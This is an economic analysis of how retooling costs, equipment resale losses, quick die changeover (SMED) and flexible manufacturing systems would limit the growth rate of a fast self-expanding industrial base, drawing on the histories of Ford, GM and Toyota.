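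Both effects weaken as the doubling time lengthens. With a doubling time of two years, the factory charge rises fivefold. Even if that charge made up its whole price, a robot would cost $500,000 and do $480,000 of work in two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less by assuming that human thinking makes up half the cost of building a robot and that AI would supply that thinking almost free.

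### Why payback is not a doubling time

Employers can use the payback period to decide whether to buy a robot, and if it were six weeks, they would buy robots as fast as they could get them. But the payback period doesn't measure how fast the whole industrial base can copy itself, partly because it depends on human wages. A robot earns $30 an hour only while people who do the same work cost $30 an hour. If robots became so common that the price of this work fell to $3 an hour, the same robot would take 60 weeks to pay for itself, even though it did the same work as before.

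Payback also leaves out the machine tools, buildings and power supply that the robot uses, and a second robot needs a second set of them. Suppose a $30,000 robot works with $600,000 of other capital and together they produce $300,000 of new capital a year, close to the ratio in American manufacturing. The doubling time under full reinvestment is then

0.693 × ($630,000 / $300,000) = 1.46 years.

If the robot were free, the doubling time would be 1.39 years. If it cost $300,000, payback against a human wage would take ten times as long, but the doubling time would rise only to 2.08 years. Binder finds an even weaker effect. He calculates from data on 402 industries that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would not significantly change the growth rate.

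Dedicated machinery can speed up growth only to a limited extent, for the same reason. Suppose a fifth of the base's capital performs the kind of motions Drexler describes, and the rest consists of furnaces, power stations, buildings and other equipment that his chains would not replace. If the base doubles every 1.4 years, making that fifth ten times as productive would cut the doubling time to 1.15 years, and making it 1,000 times as productive would cut it to 1.12 years.

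## What a design change costs: retooling and scrapped equipment

A design change rarely makes a whole production line useless, but the tooling nearly always has to be scrapped, and it is then worth little more than its steel. Some machines also become useless unless they are rebuilt. For example, a machine that drills every hole in an engine block at once can't be used as it is when the holes move. The machines may also be in the wrong order for the new product, and moving them requires new foundations, conveyors and wiring. The plant makes nothing during this work. Switching between two existing products is much cheaper because the plant already has the tooling for both.

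Lost output and scrapped equipment slow growth in the same way, so both can be measured as a fraction of the plant's value. A plant with capital productivity p that stands idle for t years does not produce new capital worth pt times its own value. At the American capital productivity of 0.49 per year, six idle months slow growth about as much as scrapping a quarter of the plant.

Suppose designs change every L years, and each change stops production for t years and destroys a share f of the capital. With full reinvestment and no ordinary wear, the average growth rate is

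g = [p(L − t) + ln(1 − f)] / L.

| Losses at each design change, every three years | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 1.41 |
| 20% of capital scrapped | 0.42 | 1.67 |
| Six months' stoppage | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| Both | 0.33 | 2.08 |

If the same two losses occurred every year instead of every three years, the doubling time would exceed 30 years. This is an extreme case because it assumes every plant in the base changes its product each time.

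### Ford in 1927

The best-known stoppage of this kind came when the Ford Motor Company replaced the Model T with the Model A. Ford had spent two decades making its machinery more specialized. Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* describes the company's growing use of advanced machine tools for an earlier car, the Model N, in 1906, when Ford sold 8,500 cars. For the Model T, Ford filled its Highland Park plant with custom-designed, high-production machine tools. The Henry Ford (2020), a museum in Michigan, exhibits the only one of these tools that still exists, a milling machine made by Ingersoll.

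Ford made its last Model T on 26 May 1927. Accounts differ on how far along its successor was. MAFCA's *A short History of the Model-A Ford*, a club history, dates the order to start work on a new car to July 1926. According to Mac's Motor City Garage's *December 2, 1927*, Henry Ford finally agreed to replace the Model T only in the spring of 1927, then halted production and put 60,000 people out of work while his engineers developed a new car. Both accounts can be right if the work begun in 1926 hadn't produced a finished design.

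The length of the stoppage is also uncertain. The Henry Ford's *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line, Ford Rouge Plant, Dearborn, Michigan* puts the factories' idle time at six months and describes a photograph of a Model A on the line on 21 October. A Ford company history page gives three months, with production starting on 27 October. That date is five months after the last Model T, so three months is too short unless some plants kept making Model Ts into the summer. Six months is plausible if it includes the slow start of the new line.

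The cost figures are round numbers that writers have repeated, not entries from Ford's accounts. MAFCA repeats $100 million for designing the car and retooling. WardsAuto puts lost sales at a reported $1 million a day, or about $150 million over five months. That total overstates Ford's loss, because the company bought less steel while it was closed and some customers waited for the new car. Even so, the stoppage may well have cost as much as the retooling.

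Neither sum was ruinous at Ford's volume. The company sold nearly five million Model As in four years, so $100 million was about $20 a car, on a price of around $500. It would have been $500 a car if Ford had sold only 200,000.

By 1949, Ford was planning a large change differently. Hounshell (1999), in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*, describes how its executives prepared to introduce new engines alongside the V-8, which Ford had made since 1932. A committee proposed moving the V-8's machinery to another building at the River Rouge complex, where it would continue to make 4,135 engines a day. Two new plants would together make 4,554 of the new engines a day. The committee expected the work to take two years and cost $187.4 million. The executives later chose a single large plant in Cleveland instead of the two, but kept the plan to move the old machinery.

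Building the new plant while the old one runs avoids most of the stoppage, but the company has to pay for two sets of equipment at once, which makes sense only if it can use the output of both. A self-expanding base usually could use both. When capital doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old, so engineers can put a new design into the plants they are about to build anyway and leave the old lines running until their product is no longer worth making.

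### General Motors and the yearly model

General Motors (GM) chose to change its cars regularly and equipped its plants for it. SKMurphy's *From the American System to Mass Production 1800-1932 by David Hounshell* (2024), a set of reading notes on Hounshell's history, contrasts Ford's plants, optimized around the Model T, with GM's use of more general-purpose machines. GM also set its machines farther apart to leave room for replacing them, which gave it some protection against the cost of a new layout. *Mass Production*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that GM could adapt its machine tools quickly and made its parts at many locations.

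Machinery was only part of GM's advantage. Its brands also shared components, and the first Pontiac used many Chevrolet parts, so a new model didn't need all new parts. GM's general-purpose machines still needed specialized jigs and fixtures, the devices that hold a part and guide the cutting tool. GM wrote these off over three years and Ford apparently over four, a difference that had little effect on the cost of each car.

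Ford's specialized plants could also produce some variety. In 1911, according to WardsAuto's *Detroit Auto Makers Confront Flexible Manufacturing as New Necessity*, Highland Park was making six very different versions of the Model T on one platform, from a two-seater to a six-seat town car. When Ford made its plans in 1949, the V-8 had been in production for 17 years, while the cars around it had changed several times. Parts of a product can therefore have different design lives. A manufacturer can buy dedicated machinery for the parts that rarely change and keep adaptable equipment for those that change often, provided its engineers can alter one group of parts without affecting the other.

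It is hard to say how much design changes cost the car industry. *The Costs of Automobile Model Changes since 1949* (Fisher, Griliches and Kaysen, 1962) is the classic attempt to estimate this for American cars. Its estimate covers more than retooling, because cars had also become larger and more powerful, and a bigger car costs more to build even if the production line never changes. The estimate therefore can't be used as the cost of replacing equipment.

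Later price data suggest indirectly that manufacturers retooled less often because retooling became more expensive. *Fashion, Styling, and the Within-Season Decline in Automobile Prices* finds that new-car prices varied less over the season in 1989 than in 1954, and attributes this to major model changes becoming more expensive and therefore less frequent. This explanation seems to conflict with Capgemini's finding that model lives fell after 1970, but Capgemini counted a major facelift as the end of a model, so companies may have been doing more facelifts and fewer complete redesigns.

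If that explanation is right, how long a design stays in production depends partly on the cost of retooling. Cheap automated engineering and toolmaking would then lead an industrial base to change its designs more often. It would spend some of the savings on these extra changes to get better products, rather than using all of them to reduce its retooling bill.

Assembly Magazine reports that Ford spent $2 billion rebuilding the Rouge in the early 2000s. This paid for a 2.3-million-square-foot assembly plant, Ford's first new one in North America since 1987, so the figure is far above the cost of retooling an existing line. Manufacturers often keep a building even when the product changes greatly. WardsAuto describes how Ford converted a former truck plant to make several versions of the Focus, a small car, including electric and hybrid ones.

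### Why specialized industries become slow to change

Ford's path from 1906 to 1927 fits a theory that William Abernathy and James Utterback published in 1978. They divided the life of an industry into a fluid phase, a transition and a specific phase. In the fluid phase, firms use general-purpose equipment and skilled workers, because anything more specialized would soon be useless. Production becomes rigid once a dominant design has won most of the market, and by the specific phase firms have replaced their general-purpose equipment with special machines for that design. The product-process matrix, which drew partly on their work, describes the same shift from flexible to rigid production.

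In a review of later research on dominant designs, Murmann and Frenken (2006) identify the shift of research effort from products to processes as one of the theory's central ideas. Each improvement to the process ties the machinery more closely to the current product, so a small change to one part upsets many carefully matched operations, and a large change makes the whole plant obsolete. Engineers continue to innovate, but mostly in ways that leave the product unchanged.

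GM is a difficult case for the theory because it kept changing its cars in a mature, high-volume industry. One reply is that yearly restyling didn't change the dominant design, a closed steel car with a petrol engine at the front. The theory would then predict rigidity in the basic arrangement, but not in details such as the shape of the doors. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because people can disagree about which changes count as basic.

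The rigidity has two causes, and AI would affect them unequally. One is organizational, since managers and engineers who have spent years refining a process know little about alternatives and may have reasons to resist them. AI engineers could study other designs without giving up work on the current one. The other cause is the money already spent on equipment. Suppose a line costs $10 a unit to run, and a better design would cost $8 a unit but need a new $20 million line. At a million units a year, the owner would need ten years to recover the money, so even an open-minded owner would refuse.

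Growth weakens this second cause. An owner who needs a second line anyway has to buy new equipment whichever design it makes, so the $2 saving makes the new design cheaper from the first unit. The old line is a reason to keep the old design only if the two products have to share parts.

### What used equipment fetches

Owners of equipment that no longer suits them can try to sell it. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, followed the equipment from three aerospace plants in southern California that shut down after the Cold War. For 127 lots from one plant, they knew the original purchase price. They converted it to current dollars and allowed for age to estimate how much value the equipment lost by being resold. On average, it sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

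| Equipment | Loss if resold immediately after purchase | What a $100,000 item would fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and loaders | 41% | $59,000 |
| Machine tools | 62% | $38,000 |
| Instruments | 62% | $38,000 |
| Ovens, finishing machines, computers and the like | 68% | $32,000 |
| Gantry profilers | 83% | $17,000 |

Gantry profilers are cutting machines, 75 feet or more long, that shape large pieces of wing and fuselage. Few other industries want them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that one bought for $5 million sold at auction for $2,500. Two even larger structures lost about 96% of their value. Their buyers had to take them apart and reassemble them, which suggests that much of the value of such equipment can lie in its already being in place.

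The ranking supports the idea that specialized equipment loses more value. But the groups other than machine tools contain only six to eight lots each, and the forklifts were unusually large. More surprisingly, machine tools, the standard example of general-purpose machinery, lost three-fifths of their value.

Even general-purpose machines have features that only some buyers need. Aircraft makers cut large pieces of metal to fine tolerances, and most other buyers won't pay for the extra power and precision. When aerospace equipment was resold, other aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable machines. Ramey and Shapiro describe a wind tunnel that could reach 270 miles an hour. Its new owner rented it to bicycle helmet designers, who had little use for the top speed.

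The rest of the reason is that finding the buyer who most wants a machine takes time, and some sellers can't wait. The working-paper version of *Displaced Capital* models the price as depending on the seller's patience and the number of likely buyers, as well as on how specialized the equipment is. The sales fit this model. A plant whose owner had plenty of cash negotiated private sales for four months before holding an auction, and sold 32% of its equipment by value to aerospace firms. A plant with an indebted owner went straight to auction and sold them less than 5%. Equipment in the private sale fetched about 55% more than equipment at auction, although less than half of that premium remained after Ramey and Shapiro accounted for who the buyer was.

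### How much of the loss came from special machinery

Airliners are the best evidence that specialization alone doesn't cause large losses. An airliner is useless for anything but flying, but the economist Todd Pulvino fitted a similar model to 391 sales of used aircraft and found a resale loss of about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. His data cover 1978 to 1991, when air travel was growing and many airlines wanted the same aircraft, whereas the aerospace plants sold their machines while their industry was shrinking. This suggests that specialized equipment holds its value as long as other firms still make the product it was built for.

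The forklifts in the aerospace sales lost 41%, although they were the least specialized equipment in the sample, so about half of the profilers' 83% loss might have happened to almost any machine sold in those conditions. By the same reasoning, two-thirds of the loss on machine tools would come from the conditions of the sale and a third from specialization. These shares could easily be wrong by a wide margin, because the sample included so few forklifts.

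Resale prices overstate the loss a design change causes on general-purpose machines, because a machine tool that stays in its plant and gets a new fixture never passes through the used market. Its owner loses only the fixture and some working time. Resale prices probably understate the loss on tooling, because the sample contains only lots that sold for $10,000 or more, which leaves out cheap tooling made for a single part.

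Most of Ford's stoppage looks like the result of poor planning. A plant full of general-purpose machines would also have stood idle without a finished design to build, and Ford made the change harder by moving final assembly from Highland Park to the Rouge at the same time. But much of the $100 million loss came from relying on specialized equipment, since even a perfectly timed change would have required new tools for a car with more than 6,800 parts. Adaptable machines would have lowered that cost but made each of the 15 million Model Ts more expensive.

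Impatience would be a severe problem for a fast-growing base. If capital doubles every year, waiting four months for a better buyer means forgoing 26% growth, about the same as the premium that Ramey and Shapiro found for private sales after allowing for the type of buyer. But such a base would also have many growing users of machinery, as the airlines did, and its planners could move a machine from one plant to another without an auction if they knew what each plant needed.

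Manufacturers can also pay more up front for machines that are easier to adapt. Managers at a car assembly plant told Ramey and Shapiro that they had paid 10 or 15% extra for machine tools they could easily reconfigure. Whether the extra is worth paying depends on how soon the design changes. In a base that doubles every year, an extra 12.5% spent today has to save 25% of the machine's price if the design changes after one year, and 50% after two. After three years it has to save the entire price, unless quicker retooling also shortens the stoppage.

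## Quick changeover between products already in production

A stamping press that makes a car's doors in the morning and its bonnets in the afternoon needs a different die for each. The plant already owns both dies, so in a changeover a crew only has to take one out and put the other in, which takes minutes if well organized. If the car maker brings out a new body, its presses need dies that don't exist yet, and the plant has to retool, which takes much longer even with good preparation. According to AllAboutLean's *The History of Quick Changeover (SMED)*, General Motors could manage a major model change within 20 days around 1930.

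### Shingo's method

The best-known method for shortening changeovers comes from Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese consultant who began teaching industrial engineering at Toyota in 1956. He called it Single-Minute Exchange of Die (SMED), meaning a single-digit number of minutes. *Quicker reaction, lower variability* (2017) traces it to observations of die changes on car makers' presses and lists its steps. For a press, the main ones are:

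1. Watch the present changeover and separate the internal tasks, which need the machine stopped, from the external ones, which don't. Crews often fetch the next die, look for bolts and carry the old die to storage while the press stands idle. They could do all of this while it is running.
2. Convert internal tasks into external ones. For example, a crew can heat a mould before the change and not inside the machine.
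3. Shorten the internal tasks that remain. If all dies have the same height where the clamps grip them, one set of clamps fits every die and nobody has to reset it. Shingo pointed out that only the last turn of a bolt tightens it, so a clamp that locks in one turn can replace a long bolt.
4. Remove adjustment. Fixed stops put the die in the right place the first time, so the crew doesn't have to nudge it, stamp a test panel and nudge it again.

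The last step matters most, because Shingo found that trial runs and adjustment took about half the time of a typical changeover. Applied to a change that takes four hours, his breakdown gives:

| Task | Share of time | Minutes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and checking dies, tools and material | 30% | 72 | Do it while the press runs |
| Removing the old die and mounting the new one | 5% | 12 | Use standard, fast clamps |
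| Centring the die and setting dimensions | 15% | 36 | Use fixed stops and standard heights |
| Trial runs and adjustment | 50% | 120 | Place the die correctly the first time |

A stronger crane could save at most 12 minutes. Preparing in advance saves 72 minutes but still leaves the press idle for 168. The crew can approach ten minutes only by also eliminating the centring and the trial runs. Cheap robot labour would lower the cost of preparation, but it wouldn't by itself remove the need for test panels.

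### Press changeovers at Toyota

Toyota worked to speed up its die changes because it couldn't afford a separate press for every part, so each press had to make many parts in small numbers. The business historian Michael Cusumano points out in *Manufacturing Innovation* that the whole Japanese industry made 31,597 cars and trucks in 1950, little more than a day's output in the United States.

Isao Kato, who coordinated Shingo's visits to Toyota, said in an interview published by the Lean Enterprise Institute that changeovers on the slowest machines took four hours in the late 1940s, then an hour and 40 minutes, then less than an hour. He put the average at 15 minutes by 1962 and three minutes by 1971 across the stamping department. Cusumano gives the same figures for 1962 and 1971, but a starting point of two or three hours. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because his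 chronology relies mainly on Toyota's own history and on the account of Taiichi Ohno, the manager who led the work.

Some of the improvement came from buying better presses. The Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *Danly 600-ton Press* page records that Toyota installed fourteen of these American presses, which had a built-in feature for changing dies quickly, at its Motomachi plant in 1960. A plant that kept its old presses might not have cut its changeover time from hours to 15 minutes as quickly. New factories have an advantage because their builders can choose machines designed for quick changes from the start.

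According to Kato, the three-minute press changeover at Toyota resulted from more than 20 years' work. A popular story instead credits Shingo with cutting the changeover of a 1,000-ton press there from four hours to three minutes. Kato recalls a single workshop in 1969, on a forging press, which cut the time from an hour and 40 minutes to about 40 minutes. Toyota's engineers got the same press below ten minutes by 1971, without Shingo's direct help. Kato does credit Shingo with the distinction between internal and external work. Norman Bodek, in *Dr. Shigeo Shingo*, rejects Kato's version and insists that Ohno asked Shingo to make the reductions, but Bodek founded the company that published Shingo's books in English. Kato's account also fits the dates better, since average changeovers were down to 15 minutes seven years before the workshop.

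Shingo claimed that the changeovers he dealt with between 1975 and 1985 fell to an average of 2.5% of their original length. The reductions measured in recent cases are smaller. Changeover time fell by 57% on a computer-controlled machining centre and by 72% in a plant that makes plastic water bottles. *Setup Time Reduction* (2025) reports that the method cut setup on a wire-coating machine to 31.97 minutes, still about three times the ten-minute target, and raised operating efficiency by 45.51%. Costa's master's project saved only two minutes on a stamping press at Volkswagen, perhaps because car makers had already made the easy improvements. All of these are single cases, and companies where the method failed have little reason to publish.

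### Lot size and lost time

Long changeovers push a plant to make parts in large lots, which it then has to store. In 1913 the engineer Ford W. Harris worked out the cheapest compromise. Let D be yearly demand for a part, S the cost of one setup, h the cost of holding one part in stock for a year, and Q the lot size. The plant needs D/Q setups a year. If it uses the parts at a steady rate, its average stock is Q/2. The yearly cost is therefore

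C = DS/Q + hQ/2.

Setting the derivative, −DS/Q² + h/2, to zero gives the economic lot size:

Q* = √(2DS/h).

Suppose a plant uses 120,000 panels a year, holding a panel costs $2 a year, and an hour of press time, with its crew, is worth $300. Cutting the changeover from four hours to ten minutes then has these effects:

| | Four-hour changeover | Ten-minute changeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per setup | $1,200 | $50 |
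| Economic lot size | 12,000 | 2,449 |
| Changeovers per year | 10 | 49 |
| Average stock | 6,000 | 1,225 |
| Yearly cost of setups and stock | $24,000 | $4,899 |

The changeover takes 1/24 as long, so the lot shrinks by a factor of the square root of 24, or about 4.9. This assumes that the whole setup cost falls in proportion to the time. If every changeover also used up $150 of test panels, before and after the improvement, the lot would shrink by a factor of only 2.6.

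AllAboutLean explains that firms usually treated S as fixed, although they could have reduced it. The formula then seemed to justify large lots, and firms had little reason to work on the changeover. Toyota (1973) went further in a handbook for its staff and suppliers, advising them to keep lots as small as possible on any press with spare capacity, since an idle press and a paid crew cost nothing extra to use. The handbook also rejects the idea that frequent setups are wasteful on expensive equipment. That advice suits a company whose sales limit its output. In a base that is growing as fast as it can build capital, however, press time is valuable and an idle press is a planning mistake.

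Fast growth also makes stock more expensive to hold. When capital doubles every year, keeping a $10 panel in a warehouse for a year costs about $7 in lost growth, compared with the $2 in the example. At $7, the ten-minute changeover saves about $36,000 a year instead of $19,000, and more if press time also becomes more expensive.

The formula counts lost press time only as a cost. Its effect on output is easier to see directly. If a press runs for 12 hours and then stops for four, it loses 4/16, or 25%, of its time. With a ten-minute stop, it loses about 1.4%. The plant can take this gain as extra output, as smaller lots, or as more kinds of part:

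| Changeover | Length of each run | Time lost | Runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 25% | 1.5 |
| 10 minutes | 12 hours | 1.4% | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 2 hours 27 minutes | 6.4% | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 25% | 36 |

The third row divides the run by 4.9, following the formula. In the last row, the press loses as much time as it did originally but makes 24 times as many runs.

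If all the time saved between the first row and the second is used for production, the same press makes almost a third more panels. The effect on a whole industrial base would be much smaller, because furnaces, power stations and buildings don't lose a quarter of their time to changeovers. If machines that lose that much time make up a tenth of the base's capital, the base would need 2.4% less capital for the same output. A base that doubles every 1.41 years would then double about 12 days sooner.

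### Sharing a dedicated machine among several products

A larger benefit is that products can share expensive machinery. AllAboutLean describes a Ford machine that drilled all the holes on one side of the Model T engine block at once. If the drilling head of such a machine came off as a unit, the same frame, motor and controls could drill every block for which the plant had a head. The machine would be as fast as special-purpose equipment during each run and could still serve several products over a week.

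This changes the break-even calculation for varied products. In the earlier gearbox example, with twelve designs made at 50,000 a year each, a separate $20 million line for each design took twelve years to recover its extra cost over a $2 million flexible cell. Suppose $2 million of the line's price is tooling for one design, and crews can change this tooling quickly. One shared line with twelve sets of tooling then costs $42 million, which is $40 million more than a single cell making all twelve designs. The line saves $30 a unit, or $18 million a year, so it recovers the difference in 2.2 years.

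Quick changeover works only if the twelve gearboxes need much the same operations in the same order, because changing the tooling doesn't change the structure of the line. The plant also has to be making all twelve already. Within those limits, quick changeover removes much of the disadvantage dedicated machinery has when products vary.

The Japanese car industry offers some support for this. Cusumano found that when Toyota and Nissan caught up with American labour productivity in the 1960s, they used about as much capital per vehicle as American companies did, although they made far fewer vehicles. Quick changeover was only one reason they could do this at lower volume. The Japanese companies bought more of their parts from subcontractors, so some of the capital may have been in other firms' accounts.

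Toyota's inventory fell more clearly, from a third of a year's sales in 1950 to about 2.6% in 1985. Short changeovers made small lots economical, but Toyota also changed how it scheduled production and deliveries, so changeovers don't account for the whole drop.

### New tooling and stored tooling

Quick changeover lets a plant use more kinds of dies, all of which have to be made. Toyota's *Section 9. Preparations for Mass Production and Mass Sales*, part of a company history, records that Toyota built a new plant to make stamping moulds in February 1957. The company needed more moulds because it was making more models, and it wanted to produce them quickly when it redesigned a vehicle. It equipped the plant with copy shaping machines, planers and boring machines, all of which can cut many different shapes. Toyota's ability to change products therefore depended on general-purpose machinery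 that made moulds rather than car parts.

Stored tooling is also capital that the base has to build, and most of it sits idle. In the gearbox example, the twelve sets of tooling cost $24 million, more than the $18 million of machinery they share. Only one set is in use at a time, so $22 million of tooling is always in storage. Sharing the line means the plant doesn't need twelve half-idle lines, but each set of tooling is unused eleven-twelfths of the time.

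Growth would reduce this idleness. If output of every design doubled each year, the plant would need 16 lines after four years. Each design could then have its own line, with its tooling left in place. Quick changeover is therefore most useful while volumes are small, and for products such as furnaces and presses that may never fill a line.

Sharing also limits the loss when a single design changes. The plant scraps one $2 million set and can keep the line working on the other eleven designs while toolmakers prepare the replacement. But if all twelve designs changed every year, the plant would scrap $24 million of tooling a year to save $18 million, and the flexible cell would be cheaper no matter how fast the crews worked.

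Making less of the tooling specific to one product would help with both problems. Toyota is trying this with giga casting, which forms a large section of a car body in one piece. For the rear of one electric car, a single casting replaces 86 parts. The moulds weigh more than 100 tonnes, and changing one typically takes about 24 hours and a large crane. According to Toyota Times' *Halving Production Processes with Craftsmanship & Digital Tools* (2023), Toyota divided its mould into a general-purpose part that stays on the machine and a smaller, model-specific part that detaches automatically. Dividing the mould is difficult because the two parts expand and contract with heat and can jam together. The article gives 20 minutes or less as a target for the change, while Toyota's *Changing the plant status quo and the future of manufacturing* describes the new mould as cutting it to about 20 minutes.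 Both describe prototype equipment, not a plant in regular production.

If the gearbox line's tooling could be divided in the same way, so that half of each $2 million set was a common part that stayed on the line, changing all twelve designs every year would cost $12 million instead of $24 million. The line would then save $6 million a year after paying for its new tooling.

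## Flexible manufacturing systems and what limited them

Even with a quick changeover, somebody has to decide what the machine will make next, fetch the tooling and start the job. Engineers tried to automate all of this with the flexible manufacturing system, a group of computer-controlled machine tools linked by automatic transport.

### How a system works

A flexible manufacturing system is built from numerically controlled machine tools, in which a program guides the cutter. Fine (1989), in *Developments in Manufacturing Technology and Economic Evaluation Models*, describes how manufacturers built on these tools. A stand-alone machine needs an operator to load the workpiece, the cutters and the program. A machine with its own small computer can store programs, and some also load parts and change cutters automatically. A larger computer can then send programs to many machines at once. A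 flexible manufacturing system adds automatic transport between the machines.

A typical part goes through the system like this:

1. A worker clamps a rough casting into a fixture on a pallet, a standard plate that fits every machine in the system.
2. The central computer picks a free machine that holds the right cutters and sends the pallet there on a rail car or driverless cart.
3. The machine takes cutters from its magazine, a rack that holds several dozen of them, and mills, drills and bores the casting.
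4. The pallet moves on to another machine or to inspection, then returns to the loading station, where a worker removes the finished part.

The next pallet can carry a different part, and the machine hardly stops between parts because the worker clamps the new casting while the machine is still cutting the old one. In Shingo's terms, the system turns nearly all of the changeover into external work. If a machine breaks down, the computer can send its pallets to another machine that holds the same cutters.

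Fine describes the promise of flexible manufacturing systems as nearly the variety of a job shop with nearly the utilization of a transfer line, a dedicated line that moves parts automatically through fixed stations. He says that in practice they fall somewhere between a job shop and a transfer line.

### The enthusiasm of the 1980s

Japanese companies began installing flexible manufacturing systems in the early 1970s. The systems spread more widely after 1975, when manufacturers started to build numerical controls around microprocessors. American industry adopted them later. *FMS in Use* (Tchijov, 1989) draws on a data bank of 799 systems in 26 countries, compiled at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. More than 60% of the 137 American systems for which it gives dates appeared after 1982.

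*An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology*, a survey of 253 facilities, found exponential growth everywhere except Eastern Europe and predicted that the "factory of the future" would soon be widespread. *Computer Integrated Flexible Manufacturing* described a shift from economies of scale, which come from making more of one product, to economies of scope, which come from making several products with the same equipment.

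Michael Cusumano, the historian of Toyota's changeovers, made one of the strongest claims for flexible systems in *Shifting Economies* (1991). He argued that linking computer-aided design to flexible machining left "little or no penalty" for low volumes, because automation removed most of the costly labour. If he was right, few products would justify a dedicated line. But removing labour does not close the gap in machine time between flexible and dedicated equipment, and each new part still needs its own program and fixture.

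According to a more cautious forecast in a National Academies Press book, these systems would be more valuable to companies that make parts in batches and often change how they machine them.

Fine gives two examples of how differently companies used automation. Matsushita's plant in Osaka had a robotic line with more than 100 stations that could assemble any combination of 200 models of video recorder with very little human help. Despite this flexibility, the plant still lacked enough demand to fill it in August 1988. General Electric's automated plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, machined a small set of aircraft engine parts, and Fine thought its main strategic value was as leverage in dealing with the company's unionized workers.

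### Similar machines in different countries

In 1986 Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School published a comparison of American and Japanese systems that became the standard criticism of American practice. He found that the two countries used similar machines very differently. As Suarez, Cusumano and Fine (1992) summarize his findings in *An Empirical Study of Manufacturing Flexibility in Printed-Circuit Board Assembly*, American companies tended to run large batches on their flexible equipment, while Japanese companies used theirs more flexibly. If so, the main limit was management and engineering, and better machines would not have removed it.

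Tchijov's larger sample supports only part of this. He considered the earlier international comparisons, including Jaikumar's, statistically weak because their national samples were small. In his own data, the average number of products per system was almost the same in all the main user countries, from 172 in France to 182 in West Germany. Other measures differed more:

| | United States | Japan | West Germany | Britain |
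|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a system ($ million) | 11.7 | 7.8 | 6.5 | about 3.5 |
| Average batch size | 128 | 104 | 181 | 166 |
| Staff reduced by a factor of | 4.7 | 6 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Machines reduced by a factor of | about 8 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

Japanese batches were 19% smaller than American ones, which is consistent with the direction of Jaikumar's finding but too small a difference to suggest a different style of manufacturing. A few systems also raised the average number of products per Western system well above what most of them made. About 64% made 50 products or fewer, and leaving out seven systems that made more than 2,000 each cuts the average to 98. Typical American and Japanese systems could therefore have differed more than the averages suggest.

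Tchijov treats the drop in the number of machines as a sign of saved capital. American systems did best by that measure, with one machine replacing about eight. But if each new machine, with its share of the transport and computers, cost eight times as much as an old one, the owner saved no capital. American systems were also the most expensive for their complexity, partly because many served aerospace companies that needed high precision. Inspection equipment made up 90% of the cost of one IBM system for making hard discs.

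Western systems paid for themselves in 3.5 years on average. Some of that return came from employing fewer people, a saving that would shrink if robots made labour cheap. A self-expanding base might then do better with ordinary numerically controlled machines, loaded by robots, than with elaborate transport systems. Japanese suppliers were already simplifying their designs in the 1980s. Tchijov reports that they cut back on equipment for delivering and storing parts and usually built a system around three or four machining centres.

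The number of different parts made on a system is an imperfect measure of how well a company uses it. *Flexibility Ratios and Manufacturing Strategy* (1994), a study of durable-goods plants that were modernizing, found that plants with a clearer strategic focus, whether on cost or on quality, scheduled fewer part numbers on their new systems. Some of the American companies may have made few different parts by choice.

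### Mix, volume and new products

Flexibility can mean several things. Mix flexibility is the ability to make different products during the same period. Volume flexibility is the ability to raise or lower output without much harm to cost or quality. New-product flexibility is the ability to bring a new design into production quickly. The Osaka plant had high mix flexibility within video recorders, but we can't infer from this how long its engineers would have needed to prepare it for a product with a different mechanism.

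In the working-paper version of *An Empirical Study of Flexibility in Manufacturing*, Suarez and colleagues measured all three kinds of flexibility in 31 plants that assembled circuit boards. Their measure of mix combined the number of board models, the number of board sizes, the range of component densities and the number of product categories that used the boards. They used more than a simple count of products because a plant that makes two very different computers is more flexible than one that makes two nearly identical ones. The least flexible plant made two boards for one category of product, while another made 2,002 models in 300 sizes.

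Plants with newer and more automated equipment had less mix flexibility and took longer to bring out new boards, although the researchers had expected them to handle more variety because the equipment was highly programmable. These plants also tended to use their programmable machines for their largest batches. The statistical analysis controlled for production volume and the number of lines, so the result doesn't simply reflect big plants being more automated.

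The same plants scored higher on volume flexibility, but this may be partly an effect of the formula:

volume flexibility = log [F / (c + r)].

F measures how much monthly output varied over three years, c is the cost in dollars of placing one component, and r is the fraction of boards needing repair. To calculate F, each year's highest monthly output is divided by its lowest, and F is the square root of the sum of the squares of the three ratios. If a plant's busiest month is always twice its slowest, F is √12, or 3.46. If that plant places components for 5 cents each and repairs 10% of its boards, the fraction inside the logarithm is 23. For a plant whose output never varies, F is √3, or 1.73. If it places components for 2 cents each and repairs 3% of its boards, the fraction is 35. The steady plant scores higher without having shown that it can vary its output, so automated plants could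 have scored well just by having low costs and few repairs.

New-product flexibility matters most for a base whose designs keep changing. In the circuit-board plants, a new board took about 12 months on average to go from the start of design to the first production batch. In that time, a base that doubles every year would build as much new capital as it had at the start, all of it to older designs. If engineers cut the delay to three months, the base would grow by only 19% before the new design was ready.

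Plants with more mix flexibility also tended to have more new-product flexibility. Both were higher in plants that reused components across their boards, had more workers in formal problem-solving groups, and subcontracted more of their assembly. Neither kind of flexibility was associated with higher costs or lower quality, but this is only weak evidence that variety is cheap, since the sample was small and the cost of placing a component ranged from less than a cent to about 40 cents.

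### Computers and people in paper plants

David Upton of Harvard Business School reached a similar conclusion about automation in an industry without machining centres or robots. *Process Range in Manufacturing*, his study of 54 plants that made fine paper, found that their ability to cope with large variations in the process differed by a factor of 20. Larger plants and those with more computer integration were much less flexible, while those with more experienced workers and newer mechanical equipment were more flexible. The result for newer equipment contradicted the industry's belief that newer plants were less flexible.

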